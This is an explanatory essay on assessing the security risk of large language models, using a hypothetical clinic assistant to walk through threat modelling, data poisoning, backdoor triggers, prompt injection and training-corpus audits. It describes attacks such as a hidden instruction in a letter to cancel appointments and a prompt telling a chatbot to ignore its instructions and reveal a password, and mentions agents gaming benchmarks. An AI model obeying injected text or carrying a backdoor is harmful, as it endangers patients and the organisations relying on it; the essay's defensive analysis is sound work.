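# Assessing the security risk of large language models when neither the training data nor the model can be fully inspected

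## What a security risk assessment needs to know, and how a language model is made

A security risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Organisations use it to decide which dangers to fix, which to limit and which to accept. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its developer derives its behaviour from an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, rather than writing it out line by line as with ordinary software. Schools, health services and software companies now build such models into their systems, and whoever is responsible for security there has to assess the result.

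### The terms of an assessment

Assessors use some everyday words in narrow senses. A standard reference for these terms is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies. An asset is anything an organisation values, including its reputation and its servers. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for instance by disclosing or destroying information. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit. Impact is the size of the harm. Likelihood combines the chance that the event begins with the chance that it then does damage. When the threat is a person, NIST estimates likelihood over a stated period, such as the next year, from that person's intent, capability and choice of target.

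Risk is a function of likelihood and impact, but NIST's guide gives no formula for combining them. NIST also cautions that assessments are often imprecise, depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors, and go out of date as systems change. Its glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains once security measures are in place.

A security risk assessment starts with threat modelling, which means working out from a system's design what an attacker could do to it, before or apart from any attack. Many practitioners organise threat modelling around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? Adam Shostack, who used to run threat modelling at Microsoft, refined the wording between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains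 that the common variant "what are we building?" suggests that a team must analyse the whole product, including the finished parts. He prefers each team to examine the part it can still change and to state whose viewpoint it is taking. In answer to the third question, a team can reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. The last question began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that somebody had found threats. Shostack now uses it to ask whether the work was effective and worth the time.

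### A clinic's assistant

A hypothetical clinic wants a software assistant to summarise patients' letters and book appointments. It pays for access to a language model that another company trained and hosts. The clinic's own developers write the application, which sends text to the model over the internet and receives text back. The assets are the patients' records, the appointments calendar and the patients' trust in the clinic.

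The developers answer "what are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram, a drawing of the system's parts and the data that moves between them. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) sets out Microsoft's notation, which uses circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for data stores, arrows for flows, and rectangles for people and systems outside. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. According to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008), the company chose these diagrams because they are easy to understand and because they follow the data, as many attacks do. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

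The clinic's diagram is smaller. It has one circle for the assistant application and two stores, one for the archive of letters and one for the appointments database. The rectangles are the patients, the outside doctors who write about them, the clinic's staff and the hosted model. A letter goes from its writer to the application and into the archive. When a doctor asks for a summary, the application fetches the letter, puts the clinic's instructions before it, sends both to the model and shows the doctor the reply. For a booking, the application sends the model the patient's request and a list of free slots. The model returns a line of text naming an action, and the application carries out that action on the database.

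Three dotted lines cross the drawing:

- Between the application and all the people who use it or write to it. Staff are on the far side too, since a stolen password makes a stranger look like a receptionist.
- Between the application and the model company. Letters leave the clinic here, and text that nobody at the clinic wrote comes in.
- Between the application and the appointments database, because the application needs only a few rights over it and the database administrator has all of them.

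The hosted model is a rectangle because the clinic does not control it. A company that ran its own model would draw a circle.

Hernan and colleagues give some rules for spotting a bad diagram. Data should not appear from nowhere or vanish, so every store needs somebody who writes to it and somebody who reads from it. A first draft of the clinic's diagram might well leave out the receptionist who prints the day's list each morning, and so miss one way the list could leak.

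### STRIDE on the appointments database

To answer "what can go wrong?", developers can use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types. Kohnfelder and Garg proposed it in *The threats to our products* (1999) for Microsoft's product teams to use during design. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper appeared in an internal Microsoft journal and was not public for more than a decade. By 2006, Microsoft had linked the checklist to data flow diagrams. Hernan and colleagues pair each threat with the security property it violates and list the kinds of diagram element that are prone to it.

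| Threat | Property it violates | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Authentication | Processes, outside parties |
| Tampering | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Non-repudiation | Processes, outside parties |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | Availability | Processes, stores, flows |
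| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have) | Authorisation | Processes |

The appointments database is a store, so the developers check it for three threats. The first is tampering, which here would mean a stranger moving or deleting bookings. They find that the application pastes the patient's name into a database command exactly as typed, so someone who types part of a command instead of a name could rewrite the table. This is an old weakness called SQL injection, and the standard fix is a parameterised query, which passes the typed text to the database only as a value. The second threat is information disclosure. A list of who is seeing which specialist is sensitive in itself, and the developers encrypt a nightly copy that was stored unencrypted on a shared drive. The third is denial of service. Hernan and colleagues remark that filling up a database is a simple attack,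 and here anyone with a patient account could book every slot in March, so the developers limit each patient to three open bookings.

The database also keeps a history of who changed what, so it is a log, and Shostack adds repudiation to the list for logs. A receptionist who can edit the history can cancel an appointment and later deny it, so the developers let the application add entries to the history but not change them.

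So far this is a list of threats and remedies. STRIDE does not rank threats, as Beyer (2026) points out in *TRACE*, so judging their risk is a further step. For example, anyone with an account could fill the calendar, but few people would want to do this to a small clinic over the coming year. If it happened, the clinic would lose some days of appointments, and in a bad case a patient's diagnosis would be delayed. With the limit in place, only someone who controls many accounts could fill the calendar. The clinic accepts that residual risk and asks the receptionist to watch for odd patterns.

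Hernan and colleagues do not claim that such an exercise proves anything secure. They have found that threats often appear when parts are combined into a system, and parts that each resist spoofing may not resist it together.

Still, the method found and removed real faults, and each step drew on something the developers already had. They knew what the program's components were and where they came from. Hernan and colleagues tell readers to include every file and setting the program touches in the diagram, which is sensible advice when someone can list them. At Microsoft, the teams that wrote a feature often modelled it themselves, and named individuals signed off the threat model as complete and accurate. Shostack counts acquired software that arrives without a threat model as an open research problem, even though Microsoft had the code in that case. The developers also had a written or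 implied specification. Only the patient or the staff may move a booking, so a change by anyone else is a fault by definition.

Finally, they could locate a fault and patch it. Microsoft based its list of threats for each kind of element on an analysis of past vulnerabilities, and Shostack describes the list as focused on problems for which the company releases updates. His teams put threats through the same process as any other bug. In the clinic's case, a developer changes the line that builds the database command, tries the attack again and sees it fail.

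### How the model was made

The model, on the far side of the second dotted line, was made quite differently. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) traces the data that goes into a language model, using ChatGPT as its example. The paper came from a working group at a seminar on network security at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

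The developer starts with a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves the text. During curation, other programs filter out unwanted pages, remove duplicates and select what to keep. The next step, pretraining, uses this text to make a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start with random values. A training program gives the model a passage, compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, though the developer has not yet adapted it to a particular task.

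In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text, such as financial documents or medical letters. People then judge the model's answers by labelling, correcting or ranking them. Usually, the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements and adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

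Pretraining costs so much that few organisations can afford it. Most fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained, often in several rounds and sometimes through several companies. A deployed model's supply chain consists of all the data, base models, fine-tuning steps, software libraries and hosts it depends on. Debar and colleagues write that a user of the model would want to know where the pretrained model originated, what fine-tuning it has undergone, on which data, and who provided them.

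Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed until the next update, but new text keeps reaching it. In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Tools let the model's output set off actions. NIST's (2025) classification of attacks on machine learning gives browsing the web and running commands on a computer as examples. The clinic uses retrieval when its application fetches a letter, and it uses a tool to make a booking.

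People whom neither the clinic nor the model company controls can therefore put text into the system at many points:

| Point of entry | Outsiders' text | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Any public page that survives curation | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | Datasets and base models from other suppliers | The weights |
| Human feedback | Labels, corrections and rankings from annotators | The weights |
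| User feedback | Conversations and ratings, if the developer trains on them | The weights, at the next update |
| Prompt | Whatever a user types | The output in that session |
| Retrieval | Letters, documents, web pages | The output in that session |
| Tools | Results that websites and other programs return | The output in that session |

### Provenance, opacity and access

Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. A letter in the clinic's archive has some provenance because the archive records its sender and date. Debar and colleagues write that most training text lacks clear provenance.

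The same group complain of opacity, which can mean two things. The first is that a developer withholds facts it knows. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to publish the model's size, the construction of its dataset or its training method, citing competition and safety. The company could end this kind of opacity by publishing those facts. The second kind would remain, because nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do with a given letter, as a programmer could tell from the code of a booking program. The model company faces this second kind as much as the clinic does.

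How thoroughly someone can investigate a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. The clinic has black-box access, and so does any patient who types into the assistant. Black-box access is enough for some attacks, which according to NIST include inputs designed to use up computing power and attempts to extract information about the training data.

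### Attacks that last and attacks on one session

Poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker may want a general effect, such as a bias in all the answers, or may want the model to behave normally until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. This conditional behaviour is called a backdoor. Debar and colleagues give the example of a poisoned model that misjudges text as positive, or outputs only single characters, when the prompt contains the words "Joe Biden". A trigger can also be a turn of phrase, a sentiment or a pattern in computer code.

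The choice of trigger affects how much the attacker has to do. Among attacks on models that classify or predict, NIST's 2025 classification describes only backdoors as needing control of both the training data and the later input, because somebody has to insert the trigger. Debar and colleagues also allow for triggers that occur naturally or that a user supplies by accident. If the trigger in the clinic's model were the name of a common drug, ordinary letters could set it off years later without any further action by the attacker.

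Poisoning is a training-time attack. It changes the weights, so it affects every customer who uses that model and lasts until the developer retrains or replaces it. Other attacks leave the weights alone and work through the input in a single session. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, attributes prompt injection to the lack of any separation between data and code in current models. It gives the example of a chatbot whose owner has given it a password and instructed it to keep the password secret. A user who tells the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and return the password may get it. At the clinic, the attacker doesn't even need to use the assistant. A letter could contain a sentence, in white type on white paper,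 telling the reader to cancel Friday's appointments, and the application would send it to the model along with the clinic's own instructions.

Such an attack can continue after its session ends in two ways. The letter stays in the archive, so the injection can happen again whenever a doctor asks for a summary, even though the weights haven't changed. And if the model company trains on the text its customers send, the letter may affect the weights of a later version. Debar and colleagues quote a 2024 OpenAI policy that allowed the company to train on content from its services for individuals unless users opted out. Whether the clinic's letters can be used this way depends on its contract with the model company.

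## Where security experts say threat modelling fails

The clinic's developers could repair the appointments database because they knew what was in it, had a rule about who may move a booking, and could edit the code. They know little more about the hosted model than its price and the address where the application sends text. Two groups of security specialists have argued in detail that this is too little for a risk assessment. Other specialists think the clinic can manage with it if the developers assume the model will misbehave and design the rest of the system accordingly.

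### The Dagstuhl group's five complications

Debar and colleagues give five reasons why assessing a language model is hard, the first being the quality and origin of its training data. Text from the web includes errors and outdated claims, and the group consider it impractical to inspect or curate such a large volume. Attackers can also read most of this text. Someone planning to poison a model can look for subjects that the web barely covers and write about those, since a few pages have more influence there. The group think it would be hard to damage a model overall this way, because the poisoned share of the data would stay small, but they consider an attack on one narrow subject feasible.

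Their next reason is opacity, and they have both kinds in mind, the developer's silence and the intricacy of the model itself.

The other three reasons concern the way people use models. Users range from children to professionals, in schools, shops and hospitals, and a reply that is harmless to a nurse may be dangerous to a child. The model is also task-agnostic, meaning that its developer did not build it for any particular job. The developer therefore cannot foresee how a clinic will use the model, and the clinic, which buys it off the shelf, cannot build in its own precautions. Finally, the technology changes quickly. Connecting a chatbot to a search engine, or starting to train it on machine-written text, changes where its data comes from, so an assessment may be out of date within months.

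Some of these reasons matter more than others. Web browsers also have varied users, serve general purposes and change rapidly, and security teams have assessed them for decades. These traits make an assessment take longer and go out of date sooner. The data and the opacity are a more serious obstacle, because the clinic cannot overcome them by working harder. The group ran no experiments of their own. They note how far complexity dominated their discussions, and they recall economy of mechanism, the old security design principle of keeping a mechanism simple enough to check.

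### The Berryville analysis

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small group of specialists in security and machine learning, published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* in January 2024. The report's best-known author is Gary McGraw, who has written or co-written a dozen books, mostly on software security. BIML says an architectural risk analysis is more or less what other people call a threat model.

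In 2020, the group described machine learning in general as a process with nine components and listed 78 risks. For the 2024 report, it repeated the analysis for language models, identified 81 risks and picked out the ten most important. In Decipher's *Q&A*, a transcript from a security news site, McGraw recalls the group's surprise that four of the nine components were now hidden in the vendor's black box. These components cover decisions such as which data to train on, how to divide it up and how to tell when training is finished. A customer who buys or rents the model accepts whatever risks the vendor chose to take. The report attributes 23 of the 81 risks to this black box.

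Recursive pollution is at the top of the list. A model produces text that is wrong, somebody puts it on the web, and a later crawl collects it as training data for the next model, which then produces more wrong text. McGraw compares this to the howl from a guitar held too close to its amplifier. The size of the effect depends on what else is in the training data. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about fourteenth-century architecture with a list of types of jackrabbit. When the researchers kept some of the original data in the mix, the model deteriorated only slightly. The large developers have ways of preventing the collapse, according to the same article.

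Data debt comes second. It is the liability a developer takes on by training on a dataset too big to check, since any errors and poison in the data end up in the model. McGraw told Rik Farrow, in an interview for the computing association USENIX, that GPT-4 had learned from 1.4 trillion data points. If each were a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 10,000 years to read them all. In the *Q&A*, he speaks of 14 trillion examples for the models of the day. Outsiders have to guess at such numbers, and McGraw answered "Fishing around a lot" when Farrow asked where the report had found its figures for the size and cost of GPT-4.

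The top ten also include:

- Improper use, as when someone applies a word predictor to medicine.
- Prompt manipulation, in which a user talks the model out of its restrictions.
- Poison in the data.
- Data ownership, over which authors are suing AI companies that they believe trained on their books.
- Encoding integrity, the danger that a model's internal representation of text, which it forms in training and which people cannot read, distorts the material.

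Only some of these risks involve an attacker. Recursive pollution and improper use can harm the clinic's patients without anyone intending to, so the list is broader than a STRIDE analysis would be.

McGraw wants to address the black-box risks through regulation, starting with the companies that build the models. He wants them to declare what went into a model, as a food company lists the ingredients on a can. He concedes to Farrow that people would learn something from such a list about what the machine has become, but not how it works. This is consistent with his remark to TechTarget that open models have the risks as well as closed ones.

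### The model in the clinic's diagram

If the developers analysed the model in their diagram as they did the database, they would first ask who writes to it. The writers include everyone whose page survived curation, the suppliers of fine-tuning data, and the annotators. Some of them worked under contract to the model company, and others are unknown to it, so the trust boundary runs through the training set. At an ordinary boundary, a program can inspect each item as it arrives. The training items arrived months or years ago, and training has blended them into weights from which nobody can pick out a single item.

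The next step would be to compare what the model does with what it should do. McGraw explains in the *Q&A* why there is so little to compare it with. A programmer who knows how to do a task writes down the "how" as instructions. When nobody knows how, a developer can collect many examples of the "what" and train a machine on them. The machine then performs the task, but people still don't know how. The clinic can write some rules for a summary, such as "name every drug" and "add nothing", but the model company did not build the model from those rules. Two doctors might also disagree about whether a particular omission matters. The problem is worse for backdoors because a general-purpose model has no behaviour that is obviously out of place. Debar and colleagues remark that a backdoor may be "just yet another task".

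The developers would also look for a way to keep instructions separate from data. Parameterised queries did this for the database, but a language model has no equivalent. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide for developers, describes conversation and instruction as parts of a single input stream. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, calls prompt injection currently unsolvable. He imagines an expenses claim for a stay at the Ritz that includes a story about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve her employees' extravagances than to argue. He expects the claim to be approved if a language model handles it and nothing else checks it. Debar and colleagues suspect that this weakness is inherent in the product, since people want a model to interpret whatever they give it.

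The last step is repair. When a doctor reports a bad summary, the developers can reword their instructions, add a filter or change supplier, but they have no faulty line of code to correct. The model company may not be able to remove a backdoor without retraining the whole model, even with data known to be clean. Debar and colleagues list this as an open question. Retesting is also less informative because the same letter can produce a different summary on each run, so one good summary after the change does not prove that the fault has gone.

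### Treating the model as an untrusted component

Many practitioners accept all of this and still think that threat modelling works. They advise developers to stop asking whether the model is sound. In NCC Group's Models-As-Threat-Actors method, developers imagine that an attacker has replaced the model and can return any text, then ask what that text could do.

This argument is strong because it holds for any weights. If the application limits the damage from every possible reply, it also limits the damage from a poisoned model, even if the developers do not know how it was poisoned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise argues that a model may summarise, draft and propose, but should not alone decide whether a tool runs or private data leaves the system. The survey traces many failures of language-model systems to familiar faults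 such as weak input checks, excessive privileges and poor logging. It rejects both the view that such systems cannot be secured and the hope that a better-behaved model will be enough to secure them.

Applied to the clinic, the exercise gives results like these:

| Hostile reply | Protection in the application | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| An order to cancel Friday's appointments | It ignores actions during a summary, and during a booking it touches only the logged-in patient's own appointments | A patient's own booking may go wrong |
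| Another patient's details | It sends the model one patient's text at a time | Details that the model company has stored or trained on |
| A web link with a patient's details hidden in the address | It displays replies as plain text, without links or images | A doctor might copy the address by hand |
| A summary that leaves out a drug | None so far | All of it |

The first three rows are tool misuse and data leaks, and ordinary engineering deals with most of both. The model may still follow the instruction in white type to cancel appointments, but the application does not cancel them.

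Specialists have begun to build methods around this idea. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which uses a healthcare system as its example, says that most threat lists do not show how one weakness leads to another. Its method uses tree diagrams to show the branching steps an attacker could take towards a goal, alongside the defender's countermeasures, and scores how easily someone could exploit each step.

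Shostack keeps the four questions and the data-flow diagram. STRIDE still covers the whole system, and for the parts that involve a language model he adds the eight prompts of PHANTOM-B: prompt injection, hallucination (output at odds with facts or sense), anthropomorphisation, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He wrote PHANTOM-B for people who call a model, and he leaves out the threats that concern those who train one. He also leaves out protections because, he says, they change faster than the threats. Under training issues, developers ask what would happen if the data were bad, by accident or on purpose. Shostack admits that a caller cannot change the data and suggests taking training issues into account when choosing a model. That is sensible, but a clinic cannot easily do it when choosing between two suppliers that both keep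 their data secret.

Microsoft begins with assets, including users' trust and the correctness of the output. It treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary. Unlike Shostack, it recommends protections, such as marking untrusted text, granting few rights to tools, checking output before it leaves the system and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. These are meant to limit the damage from a failure rather than guarantee good behaviour, and Microsoft expects some residual risk in every AI system. It claims that traditional threat modelling, by contrast, assumes risks can be removed completely. That is unfair, because accepting a risk has long been a standard answer to the third question, and the clinic accepted a residual risk on its database.

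Microsoft also wants teams to stop ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood. In a product used worldwide, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, so Microsoft says impact alone should set the priority and likelihood should determine the kind of response. This concern applies more to the model company than to the clinic. If the clinic summarises 200 letters on each of 250 working days, or 50,000 a year, it would see a one-in-a-million failure about once in twenty years. An assessor who estimates likelihood over a stated period, as NIST does for human attackers, has already accounted for scale. Microsoft's rule is still practical, because teams usually have a fair idea of how bad a failure would be but a very poor idea of how often it will occur.

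### Wrong summaries that look right

The last row of the table is a harder case. A heart specialist writes that a patient should stop taking the blood thinner warfarin and start taking another, apixaban. The summary includes only the instruction to start apixaban. It is fluent and contains no false statement, but a doctor in a hurry may leave the patient taking both drugs, which risks serious bleeding. The application did everything it was supposed to do. It had no unauthorised action to block, because the harm results from what the doctor believes.

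The developers can add checks, such as a short program that flags any drug that appears in the letter but not in the summary. This program would catch this mistake, but it would miss a summary that told the patient to continue with warfarin. To catch every error, someone has to read the letter, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends expecting failures as part of normal operation and watching for anomalies after deployment. This would help with a burst of cancellations at midnight, but much less with a misleading summary that reads plausibly, because nothing about it is anomalous.

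Shostack's PHANTOM-B has prompts for hallucination and over-reliance, and Microsoft warns that people accept wrong output when a system's design makes errors hard to spot. The usual protection is human review, but the clinic's reviewer would be the same doctor whose inattention is part of the threat. Microsoft advises rethinking a feature that nobody can defend. The clinic might decide not to summarise letters that change a patient's medication, if it can recognise them reliably.

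The Berryville group's position is also strongest here. BIML insists that securing even an application must involve engineering the language model itself. That seems too strict for cancelling appointments, since the application can block a cancellation. But it seems right for summaries, because the clinic has to know how often the model errs, on which letters, and whether anyone could have caused the errors deliberately. A model poisoned to misreport one drug would pass every check in the first three rows.

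### Can penetration testing establish security?

McGraw rejects penetration testing as a way to show that a system is secure. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report what worked. When the target is an AI model, people usually call this red teaming. "You cannot pen test your way to security," McGraw told Farrow, and he harshly criticised a plan, supported by the White House, to have hackers attack AI models at the DEF CON conference.

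Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that testers send the assistant 300 hostile letters and it handles every one correctly. An assistant that fails on 1 per cent of such letters would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean trials. These figures also assume that attackers will send the same sort of letters as the testers, but a competent attacker will look for a letter that the testers did not think of.

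Testers also have difficulty knowing what counts as a failure. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), from the security company NVISO, says that a team cannot validate behaviour it has not defined. According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, DEF CON's report similarly found that the public cannot properly red-team a model while the documentation of what the model is supposed to do remains fragmented.

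McGraw's claim is therefore correct, but it applies to all software. Nobody could certify the clinic's database by attacking it either. The developers had better grounds for trusting the database because they could read the code and see why the parameterised query defeats a whole class of attacks. The test merely confirmed it. Penetration tests have the same use in an AI system wherever there is a rule to test. Testers can check whether the application ever touches another patient's booking, and one successful attack proves that it does. McGraw overreaches when he says that NIST would try the known attacks on a new system and declare it secure if they failed. Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of NIST's classification of attacks, told Dark Reading in *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) that practically all existing mitigations are limited and incomplete, so he seems unlikely to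 declare a system secure on that basis.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test questions, do not fill the gap. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that a model can do well on security tasks without being secure. It cites Berkeley researchers who obtained near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), a separate group examined 26 popular benchmarks, identified 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, and found a significant risk of this in all 26.

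### From possible to likely

Expert analysis identifies what could go wrong but does not measure how often it does. Debar and colleagues say that some of the vulnerabilities they discussed may be only hypothetical, and that the variety of applications makes the real impact of attacks very difficult to predict. When they wrote, nobody had shown that an attacker could take complete control of a model's output. The count of 81 risks does not measure danger either. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) describes the risks of language models as an open class that nobody can expect to list in full, and includes in its own collection only those for which someone can document a harm.

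Daryan Dehghanpisheh, who ran the AI security company Protect AI, told Dark Reading in January 2024 that someone who wants to steal from a model or manipulate it has much easier ways to do so, such as finding a company's engineers on LinkedIn and deceiving them. If he is right, a threat can be entirely possible and still be rare, because criminals prefer easier methods. The relative ease of these methods may have changed since then.

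To judge the threat of a backdoor that makes the model misreport a common drug, the clinic would need to estimate five probabilities: that someone attempts it, that the text gets into the training data, that there is enough of it to change the model, that the trigger turns up in the clinic's letters, and that the doctor misses the error. The likelihood of harm is the product of the five, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. The experts make a good case that none of them is zero. But if the clinic knows only that each is between 1 and 50 per cent, the product may be anything from one in ten billion to about 3 per cent.

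## What audits show about training data and its disclosure

Two of the five probabilities in the clinic's estimate depend on the training data: that poisoned text gets into it, and that there is enough of this text to change the model. An assessor who could examine the data might estimate both more precisely. The companies behind the leading models rarely allow this, but research groups and some developers have published the text they trained on, and other researchers have audited it. The audits also provide some evidence about unpublished training data, because almost every developer uses text from the same public web.

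### What open corpora contain

A corpus is a body of text for training or study. Google researchers built the widely used Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from a single snapshot of the web that the non-profit Common Crawl took in April 2019. They removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector gave less than a 99 per cent probability of being in English, and pages containing any word from a list of obscenities. They published the scripts that created the corpus, but few people knew what the resulting text contained.

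In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the 365 million documents that remained after filtering, which hold 156 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). They counted the text by website, searched it for questions from standard tests, and compared it with the text that the filters had removed. The largest single source was Google's patent search site, and another 34 million tokens came from US military websites. The obscenity filter had removed about 30 million documents, which held a fifth of the text that had survived the other filters. It disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. It may also have removed writing on sexual health, which would matter to a clinic.

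Two years later, *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) compared ten corpora, totalling more than 35 terabytes, using the same counting program and search engine. The research was led from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. To find duplicates, the counting program computes a short fingerprint of each document and looks for fingerprints that recur. To find personal data, it looks for text in the form of an email address, a phone number or a computer's network address. The researchers then checked 100 matches of each type by hand, and the percentages in brackets below give the share that were correct.

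| Corpus | Tokens | Duplicate documents | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 154 billion | None | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) |
| The Pile | 286 billion | Over 60% | 19.8 million (43%) | 38 million (65%) |
| RedPajama | 1.02 trillion | About 50% | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.2 million (94%) |

The Pile includes some sources more than once by design, which accounts for its high rate of duplicates. The largest of the ten corpora, mC4-en, has 2.7 trillion tokens and an estimated 4 billion phone numbers, although a third of the matches checked by hand were not phone numbers.

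Checking the matches by hand exposes false alarms but not the personal data that the search missed. A search for phone number patterns will not find a web page that names a patient and describes her illness, though that information is highly sensitive. Counts of exact duplicates also miss near-copies. C4 has no exact duplicates because its makers removed them, yet Elazar and colleagues found clusters of pages generated from a template. One site had a separate page for each phone number, and other pages shuffled the same keywords, probably to rank higher in search engines. An attacker who changed a few words in each copy of a poisoned page would also evade a search for exact duplicates.

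Both groups also found test questions in the training text, sometimes with the answers. RedPajama contains one entire reasoning test, so a model trained on RedPajama may have memorized the answers. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets and did not find 67 of them. But a buyer who relies on a benchmark score needs to know whether the test was in the model's training data.

### Audits since 2025

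Training datasets have grown faster than anyone's capacity to check them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web, for personal information. The researchers' software made so many mistakes that they confirmed the flagged items by hand, which they say limited the audit to millions of items instead of billions. They also warn that duplicates in a small random sample may not be typical of the whole dataset, especially of its rare items. This limitation matters for security because a poisoned page would be a rare item.

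Software agents might take over some of the reading. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an AI agent that audits the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a large multilingual corpus. The agent can query the text and must leave evidence that another program can check. Its instructions define a fault as a problem that recurs across documents, sites or crawls, and require the agent to measure how much of the corpus the fault affects. They include the rule "A single strange document is not a finding." This rule is sensible for improving quality, but an agent following it would ignore a handful of odd pages about one drug, which is the kind of poisoning that Debar and colleagues consider feasible.

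Another recent method uses a model's vocabulary to learn about training data that a company has not published. Before training, a developer builds the vocabulary with a program that keeps merging the sequences of characters that occur together most often, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in the text. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, pornography, gambling and scams. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) turns this observation into an audit that builds a vocabulary from a sample of a corpus, classifies the tokens by looking them up on the internet, and adds up the results into a profile of the corpus's pollution. A vocabulary shows only what was common in the text, and it is weaker evidence about a closed model because the developer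 may have filtered the training text further after building the vocabulary.

### How text loses its origin

The patents Dodge and colleagues examined in C4 show that a web address may reveal little about the origin of the text behind it. More than a tenth of them came from offices that require a language other than English, although some applicants may have supplied their own translations. Suppose that a Japanese company patented a heart drug on paper decades ago. Someone later scans the patent, a program converts the image into characters, and Google's software translates them into English and puts the page online. C4 keeps the page because it looks like English prose. If the first program dropped a decimal point from a dose, nobody reading the corpus could tell, because the only record of the source is an address at Google.

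Many pages also name no author, and their dates are often lost. Dodge and colleagues had to date the pages in C4 by when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, first indexed their addresses, and the Archive had indexed only about 65 per cent of them.

Repackaging then adds more teams between the original page and the model. *OPEN-1B* (2026), subtitled *A Fully Auditable Training Run*, reports training on about 450 billion tokens from four public collections, one of which combines three others. Its developers relied on the filtering already done by the makers of those collections and added three simple filters. They did not remove the pages that two of the collections share, so the model sees some near-duplicates more than once. An auditor can trace the named collections, but the quality of the text depends on decisions that several other teams made earlier. Repackaging also spreads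 the same material across many datasets. For example, the longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama is the same encyclopaedia of 28 million tokens, which reached them through a collection of books called Books3.

Datasets can be traced by hand when they are named and their creators are known. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced 1,858 datasets from 44 collections used for fine-tuning. They recorded each dataset's sources, licence and characteristics, and built a tool that presents this record as a card. Nobody has a comparable method for hundreds of millions of web pages. Permissions also change after pages are crawled. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that Longpre and colleagues later examined C4 and two other web corpora and found that a growing number of websites restrict AI training, either in their terms of service or in robots.txt,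 the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

Machine-written text makes the origin of training data harder to trace. Dodge and colleagues expected its share of the web to rise, and developers now also generate it to train models. A full account of where such text came from would have to include the training data of the model that wrote it. Buyers often cannot begin such an account, because only seven of the thirteen companies in a recent survey disclosed which other models their own model depends on.

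### Scoring developers on disclosure

That survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each about whether a company discloses a particular fact about its main model. Of the twenty indicators about data, twelve cover how it was acquired, such as the five largest public datasets or the name of the company's crawler, three cover how it was processed, and five cover properties such as size and languages.

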